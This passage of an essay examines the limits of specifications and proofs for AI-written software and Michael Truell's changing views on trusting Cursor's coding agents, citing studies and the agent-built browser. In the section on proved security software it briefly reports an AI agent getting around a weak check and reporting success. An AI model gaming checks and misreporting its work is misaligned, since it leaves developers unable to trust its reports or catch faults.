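A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list passes this test, because an empty list has nothing out of order. More random inputs would not expose the problem, and neither would a proof. The function satisfies the rule for every input, so a proof checker would correctly accept it. The two ordinary unit tests that Livshits gives beforehand would catch it, since one of them checks that [1, 3, 2] comes back as [1, 2, 3].

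To close the gap, the specification must also require the result to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. If the counts didn't have to match, a function could turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2] and pass. For a list of numbers, the two rules together allow exactly one correct answer. But they don't limit how long the function may take, and if the shop sorts its orders by date, they don't determine which of two orders from the same day comes first.

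Sorting is about as easy to specify as software gets. If the shop asks for a clear refund page, a developer could specify that the refund button appears without scrolling, the text has fewer than 100 words and the type is a certain size. A page could meet all these conditions and still leave customers unsure whether they will get their money back. Lunnemark's richer specification languages could help with rules that are merely awkward to write down, but they would not help much here, because clarity depends on how customers react to the page, and the shop has to show it to some of them to find out.

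Experts also leave gaps in specifications for software that suits formal methods well. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct. One encoding routine passed the proofs although it worked for only one of its possible settings. A routine for deriving cryptographic keys also passed every check with its elements in the wrong order. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. A conventional test that compared the keys with known correct ones could have caught the ordering mistake. Truell was willing to let proofs replace unit tests, but a few worked examples are an easy way to find out whether the specification is right.

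Kleppmann accepts that the challenge will move to writing the specification, but he considers this progress because a specification is "vastly easier and quicker" to write than a proof. Livshits is more pessimistic, arguing that a complete specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application. These claims are compatible because Kleppmann compares the specification with the proof, while Livshits compares it with the code. Livshits's comparison is now more relevant to a company deciding whether to verify AI-written software, because AI has made both the code and the proof easy to produce.

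AI can draft the specification too, as both Lunnemark and Kleppmann suggest. Kleppmann thinks the risk of losing meaning in the translation from English is manageable. Congdon points out in reply that a reviewer who doesn't know the formal language well can't find the gaps in what the AI wrote. Kleppmann himself guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write the proofs that formal verification requires. Reading a specification takes less skill than writing a proof, but few people can do it. A company that adopted Lunnemark's plan today could have even more trouble finding people to review specifications than it had finding people to review code.

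Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, also say that the bottleneck has moved to specification and to building an accurate mathematical model of the system. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, so they benefit if it is scarce. AI can also help with specification. *Vero* let agents try to prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong, and this exposed mistakes in both. But the sorting rule would pass such an audit, because it can be satisfied and correct sorting code satisfies it.

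The checker deserves more confidence than the specification, but not unlimited confidence. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, says that readers can learn a lot from a successful check but should run some tests first if AI wrote the Lean code.

### Software that depends on other people's services

Sanger raised another difficulty in the 2024 discussion when he asked how a proof would deal with programs that call outside services, such as the payment company Stripe. Asif suggested that Stripe might write a specification of its own. Sanger replied that this would not work for everything, especially if programs start to use language models as components. Lunnemark thought it might be possible to prove that even a language model gives the right answer, which Asif called "the dream".

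Asif's suggestion would help, but it replaces part of the proof with a promise. Suppose the shop tells a payment service to refund £45 and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The shop doesn't know whether the customer has the money, and if it tries again it may pay twice. If the service promises to treat repeated requests with the same reference number as one request, the shop can prove that its code never causes a double refund. But the proof holds only if the service keeps its promise, and the shop can't inspect the service's code to check that it does.

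Livshits calls this the boundary problem and extends it to databases, caches and the many open-source libraries that ordinary applications use. In practice, developers can prove some parts and test the rest. In Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026), a developer who wrote a complete blogging site in Lean asked whether such an app could be correct by construction and answered "Partly." A few properties have proofs, but the official test suites still determine what the whole site has to do.

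### Requests that leave things out

By 2026 Truell was talking about unclear intent as a problem with AI coding in general. Citing Truell's video *The next era of AI coding*, Livshits says he described under-specification as a basic difficulty in the move from autocomplete to tools that act on a developer's intent. In Livshits's account, a request in ordinary language forces the model to guess what the developer meant, and the guess is sometimes brilliant and sometimes completely wrong. Livshits paraphrases Truell rather than quoting him, so the emphasis may not be Truell's.

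Truell has also described agents' guessing as progress. In Anthropic's *A conversation with Cursor on building coding agents for professional developers*, he said programming used to be hard because computers "couldn't fill in the gaps", whereas now it is starting to feel like working with a human colleague. He hopes people will one day build software by stating as little as possible, but the agent has to supply whatever they leave out, and neither a test nor a proof can check those additions against a requirement that nobody stated.

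Cursor's answer so far is to ask more questions before the agent starts and show more of the result afterward. One of Nelle's colleagues said on Latent Space that her requests to agents often left too much out. She now works through a detailed plan with the agent first, but it still gets some details wrong, such as adding a checkbox where she had asked for a toggle switch. A video lets her spot such mistakes without running the program. It would also work for the refund page, because a person can often recognize a confusing page without being able to define a clear one. It is less likely to help with the mistaken discount, since she would have to notice that the £48 basket should not have qualified, and the agent might never have filmed that basket.

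## How far Truell thinks developers should trust AI-written code

A developer who watches a short video instead of reading a 700-line diff is trusting most of the code without reading it. Truell has talked since 2024 about how much developers should trust AI-written code, and his remarks can seem to contradict one another.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in October 2024, Truell said he wanted the programmer to stay "in the driver's seat". He disliked the idea of building software through a chat box, because the programmer gives up control over many small decisions. For example, if a developer asks a chatbot to add gift cards to an online shop, the AI has to decide whether the cards expire and whether customers can spend them on discounted goods, and the developer may never learn that it made those choices.

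In *Michael Truell*, a 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast, Truell said that being an engineer would start to feel like "being a logic designer", who specifies how everything should work and edits a description that is much shorter than code and closer to English. He thought engineers could eventually be "less careful", but said the field was very far from that. In the meantime, he said, people who generated code without understanding it soon had something too big to change.

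That August he told Newton that Cursor was aiming for a world where people develop professional software "perhaps without even really looking at the code". Later in the interview he said that, in a professional setting, neither ignoring the code nor reading all of it line by line would really work. His middle ground was a new kind of programming language that would compress millions of lines into hundreds of thousands, which developers could read, point at and edit.

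Truell gave his best-known warning at a Fortune conference in December 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Cursor CEO warns vibe coding builds ‘shaky foundations’*). He compared vibe coding to putting up four walls and a roof without knowing what is under the floorboards. If people build on "shaky foundations" and keep adding floors, he said, "things start to kind of crumble".

Cursor's blog published *The third era of AI software development* on 26 February 2026, with Truell as the only named author. A daily.dev summary describes the first era as autocomplete and the second as agents that respond to one prompt at a time. In the third, agents work alone in the cloud for longer periods while developers define problems and review the results. Truell expected most development work to be done this way within a year, according to Wallstreetcn's *"AI Programming Star" Cursor CEO* (2026).

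### Has he changed his mind?

Truell was stating a goal when he talked in August 2025 about not looking at the code, and his December warning was about what happens to people who try it now, so the two views are consistent. He was also talking about professional software when he ruled out ignoring the code, so he wasn't telling hobbyists to read everything.

Truell's view of delegation has changed more. On Lenny's Podcast he objected to software development that feels like "talking to your engineering department" through a chatbot, and to agents that spend weeks in the background doing all the work. By June 2026 he wanted users to hand whole projects to agents for days. In September, Lindh's *Introducing Projects* announced a Cursor feature in which the developer chats with a coordinator agent, which can direct thousands of other agents and pick up work from Slack, a workplace messaging service.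 This looks a lot like the engineering department Truell had rejected, though Lindh describes it as implementing the vision in Truell's February essay.

The best defense of Truell is that he adjusted as the agents improved. Even in 2025 he thought background agents suited tasks such as bug fixes, where it is easy to say what a correct result looks like, and he wanted developers to be able to switch quickly between delegating and working on the code themselves. *Meet the new Cursor*, Truell and Asif's 2026 announcement of Cursor 3, promises the same ability to "dig deeper when you want". But a developer who doesn't know that an agent chose an expiry date for the gift cards has no reason to check it.

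The compressed language would help because a short description of the shop's rules could state the expiry date where the developer would see it. Truell and Asif's announcement doesn't include such a language. Cursor 3 offers ordinary code files, diffs, and the agents' screenshots and demos. For now, a developer who wants to understand a change without reading every line has to read selectively and use evidence of how the program behaves.

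### A game, a refund and a migration

Truell told Newton that some vibe coding is entertainment, which people try for a while and then put aside. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that vibe coding may be perfect for quickly mocking up a game, though that is the reporter's wording. It seems reasonable to infer that nobody needs to read the code for a party game that is deleted the next day. Truell's warning is mostly about software that keeps growing, so it would apply if the owner kept the game and spent a year adding features. It covers security less well, since even a small game that stores passwords can do harm on its first day.

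Suppose an agent writes 60 lines that change how the online shop issues refunds. Truell's remarks to Newton rule out ignoring the code, but don't settle how much of it to read. We infer that somebody should read all 60 lines and also test what happens when a refund request arrives twice. Truell's objection to line-by-line reading makes sense for huge amounts of code, but skipping it here would save perhaps half an hour, and the shop could pay customers twice if a mistake got through.

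A migration, which moves a codebase from one framework or system to another, is harder to judge. Lindh says Cursor has used agents for migrations spanning hundreds of pull requests. The developer reviews each one closely at first, then reviews less "as the fixes hold up". This is Cursor's account of its own practice, not a rule from Truell, but it is close to his middle ground.

Early success is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose 5% of 300 changes are faulty, at random, and the developer reads the first 30 and recognizes every fault she sees. She has about a 21% chance of finding none (0.95³⁰), and the other 270 would contain 13 or 14 faults on average. The later changes may also be harder, since Lindh recommends the feature for migrations that are "easy to start and difficult to finish". It would be safer to keep reading a random sample until the end, along with every change to sensitive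 code such as payments. That is an inference too, and Truell may have a different rule in mind.

### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

Truell offered an analogy for his warning but no data. Some of the best evidence comes from a Carnegie Mellon study of Cursor, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), which compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The researchers dated each adoption by when a Cursor settings file first appeared, usually between August 2024 and March 2025, and collected monthly data until August 2025. They then compared changes in the two groups over the same months, so that trends affecting all the projects would not count as effects of Cursor.

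| Measure | Average change attributed to Cursor |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +28.6% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +2.6%, not statistically significant |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30.3% |
| Complexity (how hard the code is to follow) | +41.6% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0%, not statistically significant |

In the first month, projects added roughly three to five times as many lines as expected. This gain in speed had disappeared after two months, but the additional warnings and complexity remained.

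This resembles the crumbling house, and the researchers found that greater complexity slowed later work. But they calculated that complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel Cursor's effect on speed, far more than the 42% increase they observed. They think many developers probably tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated and used it less. In months when developers were still updating their Cursor settings, the projects did get faster.

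The study tests Truell's warning only indirectly because it didn't record whether anyone read the code. Much of the increase in code warnings also came from the growth of the codebases. When He and colleagues accounted for codebase size in a second analysis, Cursor had no significant effect on code warnings, but it raised complexity by about 9%. This suggests the code may have been harder to follow, though the researchers note that the complexity score was designed for code written by people.

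Half the projects had three or fewer contributors, so the results may not apply to companies that require review. The tools studied are also now well out of date. The later finding that reverts did not rise at one firm doesn't contradict these results, since reverts don't measure how hard code is to maintain.

### The browser that agents built

In January 2026, a month after his warning, Truell announced on X that Cursor had used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to build a web browser. He wrote that agents had worked on it for a week without human intervention and that it "kind of works". *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the post had more than six million views. Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* quotes Truell as saying the browser had three million lines of code, while Cursor's blog post said it had over a million. Truell said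 the rendering engine, which turns a web page's code into what the user sees, was "from-scratch" and included a custom system for running JavaScript, the language of most interactive pages.

The blogger embedding-shapes tried to build the browser from the published code and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), the blogger reports going back through 100 commits without finding one that compiled cleanly, meaning it could be turned into a working program without errors. Recent pull requests had been merged even though their automated checks failed. The blogger acknowledged that Cursor never explicitly said the browser worked, but thought the company's screenshots and wording implied that it did.

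Other critics disputed the description of the project as "from-scratch". nindalf, a forum commenter, pointed out that it used existing human-written libraries to read web pages and run JavaScript. According to Briefly, Jason Gorman, who runs a software consultancy, took the project as proof that AI agents can produce broken software at scale.

Wilson Lin, the Cursor engineer behind the browser, told Willison (2026) in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that Cursor had built it to study how agents work together and never meant it for real use. About 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, and requiring every commit to compile would have left them waiting for one another. Cursor therefore allowed small errors, which other agents usually fixed a few commits later. Lin said the agents had chosen the outside libraries themselves and perhaps should have written some of those parts. One had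 brought in an existing JavaScript engine because the project's own wasn't finished. The agents had also switched JavaScript off while they worked on it.

Cursor soon added build instructions, and Willison got the browser running. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus icon. embedding-shapes was right about the published code but probably wrong to suspect that it had never been able to build, since Lin described agents checking screenshots of the browser's output during development. "Kind of works" was a fair description of the browser, but calling its JavaScript "custom" was at best premature.

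The critics found these problems by trying to build the program and looking at its list of libraries, without reading millions of lines of code. This is good evidence for Truell's view that people can check software without reading all of it. It reflects less well on Cursor, because outsiders found the problems after its chief executive had announced the result.

embedding-shapes then built a simpler browser in three days by steering a single agent. It had 20,000 lines and used no outside Rust libraries (Rust is the language of both browsers), according to Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, which puts Cursor's browser at about 1.6 million lines. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer could read the smaller browser in under two weeks of full-time work, but would need more than two and a half years for Cursor's. The two programs don't have the same features, so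 this isn't a fair contest between methods. It does show how much a person's choices about scope can affect whether anyone could review the result.

### Does Cursor encourage people not to look?

Truell's company makes it easy to accept code with little thought. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Asif said the team competed internally to see how many times they could get someone to press Tab, the key that accepts Cursor's suggestions. Truell talked about the developer "disengaging" while Cursor worked. In 2026 Nelle said on Latent Space that a developer will merge a bug fix in about 90 seconds when Cursor provides before-and-after videos.

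Lindh reports that people who mainly use Projects merge six times as many pull requests. Suppose a developer used to spend ten hours a week reviewing 20 pull requests, or half an hour on each. With 120 to review in the same ten hours, she has five minutes for each. Five minutes might be enough if the changes are small and repetitive, or if Bugbot catches most of the mistakes, but Bugbot's resolution rate doesn't measure how many it missed.

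In Truell's defense, accepting a predictable edit quickly is different from ignoring a whole program, and it could leave more time for difficult code. Cursor also gives developers diffs, tests and an AI reviewer. Lindh reports the increase in merged changes but not how long people spend reading each one, so that figure doesn't show whether developers spend the time they save on harder code.

Truell's warning about vibe coding is also good marketing. He told Newton that Cursor did not make most of its money from vibe coding, so criticizing it risks little of the company's revenue and presents Cursor as the tool for professionals. This commercial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence. The Carnegie Mellon study provides some, but not enough to confirm his account of what goes wrong.

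### Will anyone need to read code?

People who expect developers to stop reading code could say Truell is too cautious. Every's *What the Team Behind Cursor Knows About the Future of Code* (2026) reports that one of his own employees, Lee Robinson, said "The IDE is kind of dead" at an event Cursor sponsored. Cursor itself started as an IDE, a type of code editor. If one AI system writes the code and another finds more bugs than human reviewers do, Kleppmann's comparison with a compiler's machine code may apply even to code without proofs.

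Truell largely shares that goal, and he and Asif say they will keep investing in the editor "until codebases are self-driving". His best reply concerns control. A compiler translates a program whose behavior the programmer has already specified, whereas an agent also makes decisions that the request left open. Someone has to find out what it decided, for the same reason someone has to check a formal specification.

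That person may not have to read code, because an agent could list its decisions in plain English, including the expiry date on the gift cards. The list could be incomplete or wrong, so another agent or a person would still have to compare it with the code, at least for important systems. The critics may well be right that people will soon read only a tiny fraction of new code, but Truell's position requires only that people can still find and change the decisions they care about.

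### His forecast for 2026

In the August 2025 interview, Newton reminded Truell of a recent prediction that, within six to 12 months, engineers might hand off 20 or 25% of their jobs to AI from start to finish. Truell went further, saying that in a year or so AI could "in the bull case" probably do "over half of programming as it exists today" from a high-level instruction. He stressed that such things are hard to predict and recalled that in 2017 people had expected self-driving cars within a year.

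The forecast held up well at Cursor. By February 2026, agents working on their own created 35% of the company's pull requests, and Truell and Asif later wrote that agents produced most of its code. Truell overestimated some of the obstacles. He had expected that keeping AI on task for the equivalent of weeks of human work would be tricky, but the browser agents ran for a week only five months later, and Projects is designed to keep track of work for months.

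If programming means writing code, AI now does more than half of it at Cursor. If it also includes deciding what to build and checking the result, counts of code and pull requests can't show whether AI does more than half. Cursor's engineers also aren't typical, since they build the tool they use. Truell's more ambitious forecast is that agents working this way will do most development work by February 2027.
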